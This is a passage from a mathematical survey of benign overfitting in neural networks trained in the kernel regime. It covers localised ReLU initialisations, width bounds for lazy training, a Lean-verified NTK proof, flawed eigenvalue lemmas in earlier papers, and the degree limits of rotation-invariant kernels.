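*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) uses ReLU units of the same shape for a lower bound, placing about $\epsilon^{-(d-1)}$ of them on disjoint caps of angular radius about $\epsilon$. A single hidden layer can therefore hold many spikes that do not interfere with one another. Park and colleagues place the caps at random before seeing any data, so they need a very large number of neurons to ensure that every training input falls in some cap.

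Let $v$ be the probability that a random cap covers a given input. No cap covers two inputs that are $a$ or more apart, so the local neurons contribute nothing to the kernel at such a pair. If all training inputs are more than $2a$ apart, the expected kernel matrix is exactly

$$K(X,X)=gG+2(1-g)v\,I=g\,(G+rI),\qquad g=\frac{2v}{r+2v},$$

where $G$ is the matrix of the global neurons' kernel. The common factor $g$ slows training but cancels in the interpolator. The share of global neurons thus sets the ridge, and fewer global neurons mean a larger $r$.

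Park and colleagues choose the cap size so that the inputs are almost certainly separated. With

$$a=\frac12\Big(\frac{\delta}{3n^2}\Big)^{1/p},$$

the separation fails with probability at most $\delta/6$. The cap probability $v$ is then of order $\delta/n^2$, and the share of global neurons is of order $\delta/(rn^2)$. Almost all neurons are local.

### What training does to the predictor

At large width the network follows gradient flow with this kernel. On separated inputs, Park and colleagues show that its prediction at time $t$ splits exactly into a global part and spikes. Both parts use the same coefficients,

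$$\beta_t=(G+rI)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-2tK/n}\big)y ,$$

where $K$ stands for the kernel matrix above. As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and $\beta_t$ approaches the ridge coefficients. The global part then becomes ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=r/n$, and the spikes fit the residuals.

The root-mean-square size of the spikes at a new input is at most $\sqrt{na^p}$ at every time. With the chosen caps, $na^p=\delta/(3\cdot2^pn)$, so their contribution to the error soon becomes negligible. The main remaining error is that of ridge regression, for which Park and colleagues prove

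$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat f_\lambda-f^*\|^2\le\Big(1+\frac1r\Big)^2\inf_f\Big\{\|f-f^*\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2\Big\}+\frac{3\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{r}.$$

The norm on the left and in the first term on the right is the mean-square norm over inputs. The RKHS is that of the global kernel.

The proof leaves out one sample at a time. The error at a left-out sample is at most $1+1/r$ times what it would be if the fit included that sample. No competing function $f$ has a lower penalised training error than the full fit. Averaging over samples then gives a bound on the test error.

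The bound vanishes if $r\to\infty$ and $r/n\to0$. The global kernel can approximate any target of finite variance, so the first term goes to zero even for targets outside its RKHS. With $n=10{,}000$ and $r=100$, the noise term is at most $0.03\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and a target inside the RKHS adds about $0.01\,\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2$.

### Guarantees for finite width

The remaining step is to show that a finite network stays close to this kernel flow for all time. During training, a local neuron must not move so far that its cap reaches a second training input. On separated samples, each local neuron is active at no more than one training input, so only one residual can ever move it. Park and colleagues use this to show that its movement is at most $1/\sqrt n$ times their bound for a global neuron, which reduces the width they need.

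Their Theorem 4.3 shows that, for a given accuracy $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, if $n$ and $N$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the training error is at most $\epsilon/4$ and the excess risk at most $\epsilon$ at every time after some $T$. The weights also converge to a network that fits every label exactly and has excess risk below $\epsilon$. The guarantee therefore does not depend on early stopping.

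It requires about 31 million samples for $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ if a function of RKHS norm 1 approximates the target well enough. A corollary with a larger ridge makes the dependence on $1/\delta$ logarithmic, which reduces the required sample size when $\delta$ is small.

Theorem 4.5 extends this to full benign overfitting. Under a single schedule of caps, ridge, widths and times that depends only on $n$ and $d$, the excess risk of the exactly interpolating limit tends to zero in probability. This holds for every distribution of labels between $-1$ and $1$, and the target need not be smooth. If the target lies in the RKHS of the global kernel and $r=\sqrt n$, the excess risk is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$.

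Park and colleagues note that bounds by Barzilai and Shamir already imply consistency for mixtures of global and local kernels like theirs, if the noise is independent of the inputs. They also credit Mücke and Steinwart with constructing consistent interpolating ReLU networks with two hidden layers directly, without gradient training. The advance by Park and colleagues is to reach a consistent interpolating network by gradient flow, at finite width, from initial weights chosen without using the data.

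### The price in time and width

Fitting the noise is slow because few neurons can do it. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least about $2v$, which is of order $\delta/n^2$. Training errors shrink at a rate of at least this eigenvalue divided by $n$, up to a factor of 2, so fitting the noise takes time of order $n^3$, up to logarithmic factors.

A width of order $n^8+n^{6+8/p}$, again up to logarithms, is sufficient for the rate of $n^{-1/2}$. This is $n^{14}$ for inputs on a circle, $n^{10}$ on an ordinary sphere and $n^8$ when $d$ is 5 or more. The width is this large because the caps are tiny, and even a small shift in a neuron's weights can change which inputs activate it.

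The schedule of Theorem 4.5 with $n=1000$, $d=3$ and $r=\sqrt n$ gives these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Radius of a local cap, $a/2$ | 0.000055 |
| Probability that a cap covers a given input, $v$ | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| Share of global neurons, $g$ | $4.8\times10^{-11}$ |
| Time after which the guarantee holds | $2.3\times10^{12}$ |
| Sufficient width, with all constants | more than $10^{45}$ |

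No one could build a network of that width. The bound is only a sufficient condition, and Park and colleagues leave the best possible widths and times open. But some of the width is due to the design itself. With $v=7.5\times10^{-10}$, a network needs about 1.3 billion hidden neurons before the average training input activates even one local neuron.

### What remains open for standard networks

These theorems show that training in the kernel regime does not by itself make overfitting harmful in fixed dimension. Park and colleagues' network uses the ordinary ReLU and stays in the kernel regime throughout training, yet its overfitting is benign. The ReLU tangent kernels that provably overfit harmfully come from an initialisation that does not change with $n$, so their fitted functions cannot have narrow enough spikes.

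Networks used in practice have the usual random weights and no built-in scale that shrinks as the sample grows. If such a network is wide enough to train lazily, the lower bounds for fixed kernels still apply to it. Both constructions prove that benign overfitting is possible, but they require choosing $r$ and the spike width as functions of $n$. Anyone able to do that could instead run ridge regression with the smooth kernel and get about the same test error without fitting the noise.

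Park and colleagues leave open the cases of discrete training steps and non-uniform inputs. They also ask whether localised neurons can develop during training from an initialisation that does not depend on $n$. That would require hidden weights to move much further than they do in the kernel regime.

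## Theorems on finite networks trained by gradient descent

A finite-width network closely approximates its kernel model as long as training barely changes its weights. Most of the theorems so far describe the linearised model, so they apply to a trained network only if its weights stay close to their initial values until it has fitted the noise. A standard argument proves that this happens in very wide networks, but the widths it requires are far too large to be practical.

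### Why the weights stay close to their starting values

Let $K_t$ be the tangent kernel matrix of the training inputs at time $t$, and $r$ the vector of training errors. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\frac1n K_t\,r .$$

This equation is exact for the nonlinear network. The linearised model obeys the same equation with $K_0$ in place of $K_t$, so the task is to show that $K_t$ hardly changes.

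The argument is simplest for an activation whose derivative $\sigma'$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and has slope at most 1. Suppose that the inputs have length 1, the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, the network starts as the zero function, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0$.

1. While the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is at least $\lambda/2$, the errors shrink exponentially: $\|r(t)\|\le\sqrt n\,e^{-\lambda t/2n}$.
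2. The gradient for a single neuron has length at most $\|r\|/\sqrt{nN}$. Integrating this over the whole of training shows that no neuron moves further than $2n/(\lambda\sqrt N)$.
3. If no neuron moves further than $\delta$, each entry of the kernel matrix changes by at most $2\delta$ and each eigenvalue by at most $2n\delta$. With $\delta=2n/(\lambda\sqrt N)$, the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda/2$ if $N>64\,n^4/\lambda^4$.

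The first step assumes what the third concludes, but a proof by contradiction avoids circularity. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue falls to $\lambda/2$, and consider the first time it does. Steps 1 and 2 hold up to that time, so step 3 implies that the eigenvalue is still strictly above $\lambda/2$ then. This is a contradiction, so the eigenvalue never falls to $\lambda/2$.

The derivative of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so step 3 requires counting the neurons that switch on or off instead. A neuron with Gaussian initial weights can switch at a training input only if the inner product of those weights with the input lies within $\delta$ of zero. The probability of this is about $0.8\,\delta$, so the required width has the same powers of $n$ and $\lambda$.

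These steps prove that the network fits every label. A result on benign overfitting for the kernel applies to the network only if the network also matches the kernel's predictions at new inputs. Equally crude bounds put the difference between their predictions at order $n^3/(\lambda^3\sqrt N)$, so $N$ must be well above $n^6/\lambda^6$ to make it small.

The required width depends as much on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix as on the sample size $n$. In high dimension, this eigenvalue stays near the self-induced ridge, which is $1/4$ for the ReLU. For the ReLU kernel with biases and evenly spread inputs that fill $p$ dimensions, it falls like $n^{-1/p}$, so the width needed just to fit the labels grows like $n^{4+4/p}$, which is $n^8$ when $p=1$.

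### Trading width for output scale

Multiplying the network's output by $\alpha$ makes every gradient $\alpha$ times larger and the kernel $\alpha^2$ times larger. The errors shrink $\alpha^2$ times faster, so each neuron moves only $1/\alpha$ times as far in total. The condition in step 3 becomes

$$\alpha\sqrt N>\frac{8n^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is still the eigenvalue at $\alpha=1$. A tenfold increase in scale therefore does as much as a hundredfold increase in width. This is why Chizat and colleagues attributed lazy training to scale.

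Increasing the scale $\alpha$ cannot replace the width condition in Montanari and Zhong's theorems, which require slightly more parameters than samples. But their bound on the excess risk can apply to a network only a little wider than this threshold, if the network's output is zero at initialization and $\alpha$ is large enough.

For a ReLU network with $d=1000$, $n=10{,}000$ and 1000 neurons, the argument above requires $\alpha$ of about $3\times10^8$ to fit the labels, and a larger $\alpha$ to match the kernel's predictions. At $\alpha=1$ it requires about $10^{20}$ neurons, although ten neurons already have as many hidden weights as there are samples. These widths are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

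### A machine-checked proof

In November 2026, Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, published a version of this argument that the proof assistant Lean has checked in full. The network has two layers and trains both, with fixed biases and paired initialisation. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

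$$\|r(t)\|^2\le\|y\|^2e^{-\lambda_0t/2} .$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix. The exponent has no factor $1/n$ because the loss sums over samples instead of averaging over them.

The activation must be bounded, with a bounded derivative that does not change too abruptly. This covers tanh and the sigmoid but excludes the ReLU. The theorem also assumes that $\lambda_0$ is positive. This fails for tanh when every hidden weight and bias starts at zero and $n>d$, because the kernel then reduces to the plain inner product, whose matrix is singular. Earlier work proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive for Gaussian weights without biases if no two inputs are parallel, but the Lean proof does not include that result.

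Zhu calculated the widths that the theorem requires for tanh networks on small sets of random inputs, with $\delta=0.01$:

| | $n=16$, $d=8$ | $n=32$, $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated $\lambda_0$ | 0.048–0.066 | 0.054–0.086 |
| Width for the kernel to start near its limit | $1.8$–$2.7\times10^8$ | $3.9$–$9.0\times10^8$ |
| Width for the kernel to stay there | $2.5$–$5.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.0$–$5.5\times10^{16}$ |
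| Width at which hidden weights equal samples | 2 | 2 |

The condition in the third row grows like $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, as in step 3, so the theorem does not apply to any network trained in practice.

Formalising the standard proof revealed no errors, but it sharpened the informal analysis in two places. The first is the step showing that the kernel starts near its limit, which requires a bound on the variance of a sum of random matrices, one per pair of neurons. The usual bound multiplies the number of matrices by the square of their largest possible size. Using their actual covariance, which is much smaller, reduces the estimated width for the kernel to start within 0.3 of its limit by a median factor of 45 at $n=16$ and 103 at $n=32$. At $n=32$, the width drops from 1.7 million neurons to about 17,000. The main theorem does not yet use this improvement, which would not change the much larger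 widths in the third row.

The choice of norm for the weights also affects the bound on the linearisation error. This error is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared movement of the weights. If we measure a weight change by the largest movement of any one neuron, the second derivative can grow like $\sqrt N$, because the contributions of all the neurons add up. A movement of order one then gives an error bound that grows with width. In the Euclidean norm over all weights, the second derivative falls like $1/\sqrt N$ and the total movement stays bounded, so the error also falls like $1/\sqrt N$.

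Zhu points out that the growing bound reflects a weak method of proof and does not mean that the linearisation fails. The main theorem's own estimates show that each neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$. Since $\sqrt N$ times the square of this is again about $1/\sqrt N$, they give a bound that shrinks as $N$ grows.

The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement, which is the circular part of the argument, but the final version proves it. The theorem covers only training error, not predictions at new inputs.

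### A claim of benign overfitting for any bounded target

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, make a much stronger claim. The paper precedes their work on localised initialisation and uses ordinary Gaussian weights, paired so that the network starts from zero. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. The main theorem states that if $n$, $d$ and $N$ are large enough, the training error and the excess risk are both at most $\epsilon$ at time

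$$T=\frac{2}{\lambda_\epsilon}\log\frac2\epsilon .$$

Here $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the smallest kernel eigenvalue needed to approximate the target to within a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon/4$. The largest kernel eigenvalue is $1/(4d)$, so $T$ is at least $8d\log(2/\epsilon)$.

One way to bound the excess risk is to compare the trained network with a hypothetical network of the same architecture trained on the whole population instead of a sample. The distance between the two networks is the estimation error, and the distance from the hypothetical network to the target is the approximation error. This approach does not require the target to lie in the kernel's RKHS.

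The claim about training error is false. It relies on a lemma that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least $n/(5d)$. The assumptions require $n\ge90\,C^2d$, where $C$ must be at least 1 for the random-matrix bound in the proof to hold, so the lemma implies that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 18. But every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is $1/2$, so the eigenvalues average $1/2$ and the smallest cannot be larger than that.

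The proof mistakenly treats the smallest eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix $XX^\top$ as positive. It is zero, because the matrix has rank at most $d$ and $n$ is larger than $d$.

A short calculation shows how much noise remains at time $T$. With their loss, which has no factor of $1/2$, the noise that a fixed kernel leaves in the training error is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ times the average of $e^{-4\lambda_it/n}$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the kernel matrix. Since these average $1/2$ and the exponential is convex, the remaining noise is at least $\sigma_\varepsilon^2e^{-2t/n}$. At $t=8d\log(2/\epsilon)$ this equals

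$$\Big(\frac\epsilon2\Big)^{16d/n}\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=90d$, at least 59% of the noise variance remains in the training error, and the share rises with $n/d$. According to the theorem's proof, however, the whole training error is below 0.0025. The later paper by the same authors also contradicts the claim, since it proves that fitting noise with a fixed kernel takes time of order $n$ or more.

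### Which samples, dimensions and targets the assumptions allow

A longer $T$ would fit more noise, and targets that need smaller eigenvalues do have a longer $T$. However, the paper's other assumptions rule these targets out. One assumption limits $n$ to at most $\tfrac\delta6e^{2d}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Two others, which control the sampling error that builds up during training, together require roughly

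$$n\ge\Big(\frac{28}{\epsilon}\Big)^2e^{4T/d}.$$

For a linear target, $T/d=8\log(2/\epsilon)$, and the requirement becomes $n\ge(28/\epsilon)^2(2/\epsilon)^{32}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ this is more than $10^{46}$ samples, and a similar condition on width requires more than $10^{340}$ neurons. The dimension $d$ must also exceed $16\log(6N/\delta)$, which at this width and $\delta=0.1$ is about 12,600.

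For a target with a quadratic part, the relevant eigenvalue is about $1/(\pi d^2)$, so $T$ is about $2\pi d^2\log(2/\epsilon)$. The sample size would have to be larger than $(2/\epsilon)^{25d}$ and smaller than $e^{2d}$, which is impossible for any $\epsilon$ up to 1. The eigenvalues are smaller still for higher even degrees and zero for odd degrees from 3 upwards. The assumptions therefore allow only targets within $\epsilon/4$ of a constant plus a linear function. A constant part lengthens $T$ to about $4\pi d\log(2/\epsilon)$, which still leaves at least 43% of the noise variance at $\epsilon=0.1$ and $n=90d$.

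The assumptions also exclude any non-constant target that stays fixed as $d$ grows, once $\epsilon$ is small enough. The values of a linear function on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly Gaussian, so they are unbounded unless the function shrinks as $d$ grows. Any fixed, bounded, non-constant function of the rescaled coordinate $\sqrt d\,x_1$ therefore has a part above degree 1. For the sign function, this part has a root-mean-square size of about 0.60, so the assumptions would require $\epsilon$ to be at least 2.4.

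Park and colleagues therefore do not prove benign overfitting in this paper for either arbitrary or simple targets. Their bound on the excess risk may still hold despite the error, because over a training time of $8d\log(2/\epsilon)$ no neuron can move further than $32\log(2/\epsilon)\sqrt{d/N}$, which is only a logarithmic factor above the movement bound they derived from the false lemma. The result would then be about early stopping, in which a network predicts a nearly linear target accurately before it has fitted the noise.

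One part of their method does improve on the basic argument. In high dimension the inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ is of order $n/d$ instead of $n$. Combined with the correct smallest eigenvalue, this estimate lowers the width sufficient to fit all the labels from order $n^4$ to order $n^4/d^3$. For $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the sufficient width falls from $10^{20}$ neurons to about $5\times10^{12}$. Their own figure, a width proportional to $n/d$ up to logarithms, depends on the false lemma.

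### Classification with flipped labels

Classification requires only that the network's output has the right sign. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, use this to study ReLU networks of any depth in the kernel regime. Their inputs form two clusters, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a share $q<1/2$ of the labels is flipped. Stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss makes one pass over the data. They assume that the tangent kernel is larger on average for two inputs of the same class than for two of different classes, by some $C>0$. The test error is then at most

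$$q+\exp\!\bigg(\!-c\,\Big(\frac{n\,s\,(1-2q)\,C}{\mathrm{Lip}}\Big)^{2}\bigg),$$

where $s$ is the step size, $\mathrm{Lip}$ is the steepest slope of the trained network as a function of its input, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the clusters. No classifier can have a test error below $q$.

Each correctly labelled example moves the output for its class toward the correct sign, and each flipped example moves it away. The net effect of $n$ examples is proportional to $n(1-2q)$. Because the clusters are concentrated, the output rarely differs enough from its average to have the wrong sign.

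The theorem does not show that the network has fitted the flipped labels after this single pass. Zhu and colleagues argue separately that stochastic gradient descent can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero.

The printed conditions also conflict when the network is wide. In the paper's parameterisation the gradient has length of order $\sqrt N$, but the theorem requires a step size that shrinks only like a power of $1/\log N$. The first step would therefore move the weights far outside the small neighbourhood where the proof requires them to stay. A step size of order $1/N$ would avoid this, and the bound might keep its form because the kernel grows like $N$.

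Classification is easier than regression because a large error in the output need not change its sign. A predictor that returns 0.1 times the correct label of $\pm1$ at every new input classifies perfectly, but its mean squared error is 0.81. Label noise can also shift the output by a fixed amount without changing any decision, as long as the classes are well separated.

Even so, label noise can increase classification error in the kernel regime. Lai and colleagues proved that a wide network with one input joins neighboring training labels with straight lines. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ throughout some interval, and a share $q$ of both training and test labels there is flipped. The fitted line has the wrong sign wherever the nearer training label is wrong, so the test error is $2q(1-q)$. At $q=0.1$ this is 18%, compared with the best possible 10%.

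Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for regression when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. The bound approaches a constant of order $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, so it is as consistent with tempered overfitting as with the benign overfitting they say it verifies. The regression bound relies on a lower bound for the smallest kernel eigenvalue that grows like $n/d$. For two layers, every diagonal entry of their kernel matrix equals 2, so the smallest eigenvalue is at most 2. The lower bound exceeds 2 once $n/d$ is above about 70, so it is false for those ratios, for the same reason as the lemma in the paper by Park and colleagues.

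### What a random starting function leaves behind

Most of these theorems use paired initialisation, which makes the network's starting function $f_0$ zero. Standard networks start from a random $f_0$, and part of it stays in their predictions after training. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) gives the formula for networks of any depth.

The excess risk due to a nonzero initial function $f_0$ is easy to calculate for a two-layer ReLU network in high dimension. At $\alpha=1$, $f_0$ has a mean square of $1/2$ at every width. Of this, 0.159 is constant, 0.250 linear, 0.080 quadratic and 0.011 of higher degree. If $n$ lies well between $d$ and $d^2$, kernel regression cancels the constant and linear parts but not the rest, so the excess risk tends to at least 0.091, even if the target is linear and the labels contain no noise. If $n$ lies well between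 $d^2$ and $d^4$, the remainder is 0.011. The linearised network that overfits benignly when its output is initialised at zero therefore fails to do so at any width under standard initialisation.

A smaller output scale $\alpha$ helps because the leftover error is proportional to $\alpha^2$. But the condition for lazy training depends on $\alpha\sqrt N$, so reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 requires the width $N$ to be a hundred times larger.

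### Large steps and long training

Because real training takes steps of finite size, gradient descent on the linearised model converges only if the step size is below $2n/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Above this limit the linearised model diverges, but the network itself may still converge because its kernel can change during training.

A network with a single training input of 1, a label of 0 and no nonlinearity shows how. Let $f=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_ja_jw_j$ and train both sets of weights on the loss $f^2/2$. The tangent kernel is the single number $k=\frac1N\sum_j(a_j^2+w_j^2)$, and one step of size $s$ gives exactly

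$$f_{\text{new}}=f\Big(1-sk+\frac{s^2f^2}{N}\Big),\qquad k_{\text{new}}=k+\frac{sf^2}{N}(sk-4).$$

If $sk$ is below 2 and $f$ starts at order one, $f$ shrinks and $k$ changes only by order $1/N$. If $sk$ is between 2 and 4, $f$ grows at first. Once $f^2$ is of order $N$, each step lowers $k$ by an amount that does not vanish with width, and $f$ can converge after $sk$ has dropped below 2. The fixed-kernel theorems therefore do not describe the result in this second range, even for very wide networks.

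Training for too long relative to the width has a similar effect. By time $t$ each neuron has moved at most $t/\sqrt N$, so a network of any width follows its kernel at first. In the ReLU example with $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, learning a linear target takes time of order $4d=4000$, and fitting the noise takes $4n=40{,}000$. A network can therefore follow its kernel until it has learned the target and then depart from it while fitting the noise, so agreement early in training is not evidence that the two interpolate in the same way.

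### Disputed effects of width and depth

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute the usual account, in which a very wide network keeps its initial features. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a sample of text and measured how much the last hidden layer changed. The total change was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000. Averaged across inputs, no single neuron changed by more than about 0.10 at the smaller width or 0.14 at the larger. They conclude that the changes in individual neurons still have a combined effect even as each one vanishes, and that the division between lazy training and feature learning may be too simple.

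The standard theory already accounts for the combined effect of the neurons' movements. If $N$ neurons each move by about $1/\sqrt N$, their total movement is of order one at every width. For the kernel to stay fixed, this total only has to be small compared with the size of the whole layer, which grows like $\sqrt N$. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden features changes during training. By the same count, this change is of order one, but the inner product is of order $N$, so as $N$ grows the change vanishes from the average that defines the kernel.

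The measured root-mean-square change per neuron rose from 0.049 to 0.061 between the two widths, so these networks do not yet show the decrease toward zero that the theory predicts for very large widths.

If a network is deep relative to its width, its tangent kernel varies greatly from one random initialisation to another, so no fixed kernel describes it. If the width is infinite and the depth then grows, the kernel is fixed but loses almost all information about the inputs. For a ReLU network on the sphere, the normalised kernel tends to 1 for identical inputs and to $1/4$ for different ones. Up to a constant factor, this limit is the previous section's constant kernel plus a perfect spike, with $r=3$. Its interpolator fits all the noise almost harmlessly but learns only the average of the target. St-Arnaud and colleagues avoid this loss of information by letting the depth grow slowly with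 the sample size and stopping training at a suitable time, so their result does not cover networks trained until they fit every label.

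## Theorems on which functions kernels and networks can learn

To overfit benignly, a network must both learn the target and fit the noise. When the inputs have no preferred direction, a fixed kernel can learn only low-degree polynomials. Networks whose hidden weights change during training can learn some high-degree targets from far fewer samples than a fixed kernel needs, if the target depends on only a few directions of the input.

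### The degree limit

When inputs are uniform on a sphere and the sample size is well above $d^\ell$ but well below $d^{\ell+1}$, the excess risk of kernel regression is at least the squared norm of the target's component above degree $\ell$. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) first stated this lower bound. Li and colleagues report that it holds for every predictor of the form $\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$, whatever the coefficients $a_i$. Changing the ridge penalty or the stopping time therefore cannot bring the risk below it.

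The reason is that the degree-$k$ part of such a predictor is a combination of only $n$ functions, one per training input, while there are $M_k$ independent polynomials of degree $k$. Since the inputs have no preferred direction, the $n$ functions capture on average at most a fraction $n/M_k$ of any degree-$k$ target. If $n$ is far below $M_k$, the predictor misses nearly all of the target.

This argument also applies to simple targets. A function of a single direction is as hard for the kernel to learn as a generic polynomial of the same degree, because the kernel treats all directions alike. Montanari and Zhong give an example of a target that depends on one direction and has 40% of its variance in degree 1, 40% in degree 2 and 20% in degree 4. When $n$ is well below $d^3$, the kernel learns none of the degree-4 part.

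### A cubic in one direction

Let $d=100$, let the inputs have length $\sqrt d$, and write $t=\langle u,x\rangle$ for a fixed unit vector $u$. Then $t$ is nearly standard normal, and the target

$$f^*(x)=\frac{t^3-3t}{\sqrt6}$$

has variance close to 1, almost all of it in degree 3. There are $M_3=171{,}600$ polynomials of that degree. With 10,000 samples, any kernel predictor misses at least 94% of the target on average. Capturing half of it takes at least 85,800 samples.

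An actual tangent kernel needs more samples. For a ReLU network with trainable biases that start at zero and inputs rescaled to length one, degree 3 has weight $1/(12\pi)\approx0.027$ in the kernel, and all higher degrees together have weight 0.155. With these weights, Misiakiewicz's formula for sample sizes near a power of $d$ gives a missing share of about 86% at 100,000 samples and 28% at a million.

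The kernel method needs so many samples because it does not learn $u$. If $u$ were known, it would be enough to fit a cubic in one variable, which has only four coefficients.

### Which functions are learnable in fixed dimension

Ju and colleagues asked which targets the ReLU kernel without biases can learn when $d$ is fixed. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and their class of learnable functions consists of

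$$f_g(x)=\int K(x,z)\,g(z)\,d\mu(z).$$

Here $K$ is that kernel, $\mu$ is the uniform distribution on the sphere, and $g$ is any function whose absolute value has a finite integral, possibly with point masses added. The class is a natural candidate because the infinitely wide interpolator belongs to it, with one point mass at each training input.

Their Theorem 1 applies when $g$ is bounded and the network is wide enough. At almost every input, with a probability that tends to one as $n$ grows and $N$ grows fast enough, the prediction error is at most

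$$n^{-\frac12(1-\frac1q)}+\big(1+\sqrt{Jn}\big)N^{-\frac12(1-\frac1q)}+\sqrt{Jn}\,\|\varepsilon\| .$$

The number $q\ge1$ can be chosen freely, $\varepsilon$ is the vector of label errors, and $J$ grows slightly faster than $n^{2(d-1)}$. With clean labels and infinite width, only the first term remains, and for large $q$ it falls almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, so the kernel learns every such target. At finite width, the middle term is small only if $N$ exceeds $n^{2d-1}$, which is $n^5$ when $d=3$.

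The bound is too weak to show benign overfitting when labels are noisy. The length of $\varepsilon$ is about $\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so the bound's noise term grows at least as fast as $n^d\sigma_\varepsilon$. The true effect of noise is much smaller. In two-dimensional simulations, Ju and colleagues found that the harm from noise barely changed with $n$, as one would expect from tempered overfitting.

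A lower bound also holds for targets outside the class. The infinitely wide interpolator always lies in the class, so its root-mean-square error is at least the target's distance from the class, whatever the sample size and even if the labels have no noise.

### Odd powers and biases

A ReLU network without biases cannot learn an odd power such as $\langle x,a\rangle^3$ completely. The ReLU equals $s/2+|s|/2$, so each neuron computes a linear function plus an even one. The linearised network has the same restriction. One neuron's contribution to it is

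$$\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\langle\delta,x\rangle=\tfrac12\langle\delta,x\rangle+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\langle\delta,x\rangle .$$

The first term is linear, and the second is even because it is a product of two odd functions. A sum of such terms therefore has no odd component of degree 3 or more. Changing the hidden weights does not help, because the full network has the same restriction.

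Ju and colleagues prove that these are the only missing degrees. Powers 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on all lie in the learnable class. Odd powers from 3 up have a linear part that the kernel can learn, so their distance from the class is less than their whole norm, not equal to it as Ju and colleagues state. On the circle, for example, $\cos^3\theta=(3\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)/4$, so the kernel can learn 90% of the cube's squared norm and misses only the $\cos3\theta$ part.

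Adding a bias removes the restriction. Ju and colleagues explain that a bias acts like an extra input coordinate fixed at a constant $c$. Even powers of the extended input then contain odd powers of the original one. With $z=\langle x,a\rangle$,

$$z^3=\frac{(z+c)^4-(z-c)^4}{8c}-c^2z ,$$

and every power on the right is learnable.

Ju and colleagues set $c$ to $1/\sqrt d$, so the factor $1/(8c)$ grows like $\sqrt d$. In the kernel's expansion, the cubic part then has a weight of only about $1/(3\pi d)$. By a rough count, the kernel needs order $d^4$ samples to learn a cubic, instead of the $d^3$ it needs when the bias has constant weight, as in the example with $d=100$.

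### Inputs that vary mostly in the relevant directions

The degree limit is less severe if the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the target. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied targets that depend on only $d_0$ of the $d$ directions. Each relevant direction has $V\ge1$ times the variance of an irrelevant one. For kernels that depend only on the inner product, the dimension $d$ gives way to an effective dimension

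$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\Big(d_0,\frac dV\Big).$$

If $n$ lies well between $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ and $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell+1}$, the excess risk approaches the squared norm of the target's component above degree $\ell$, and the contribution of label noise vanishes. The theorem assumes a smooth kernel with positive weight on every degree up to $\ell$. The ReLU kernel is not smooth where its two inputs are equal, so the theorem does not formally cover it.

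With $d=1024$ and $d_0=16$, a kernel needs about a million samples to learn a quadratic target if all directions have equal variance. It needs about 16,000 if the variance is 8 times larger in the 16 directions the target depends on, and about 256 if it is 64 times larger. At a ratio of 64, the kernel does as well as one that uses only those 16 directions.

Ghorbani and colleagues also compared how many neurons each model needs when data are unlimited. To approximate a polynomial of degree $k$, the linearised network needs more than about $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,k-1}$ neurons. A network with freely chosen hidden weights needs only about $d_0^{\,k-1}$, whatever the variance ratio, because it can align all its hidden weights with the relevant directions. For a cubic target and equal variances, the linearised network needs about a million neurons and the full network about 256. The comparison concerns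 the best possible weights and does not show that gradient descent finds them.

Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, showed that the degree limit also applies to non-uniform inputs. Their theorem covers kernels that do not change when both inputs rotate together, including tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth. The inputs may have unequal variances, and the relevant dimension is then the effective rank $r_0$ of their covariance. Changing the kernel's bandwidth does not remove the limit.

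Their bound on the degree is looser than the sharp one for uniform inputs. If $n$ grows like $r_0^{1.5}$ and the inputs lie on a sphere, it allows polynomials up to degree 3 rather than degree 1.

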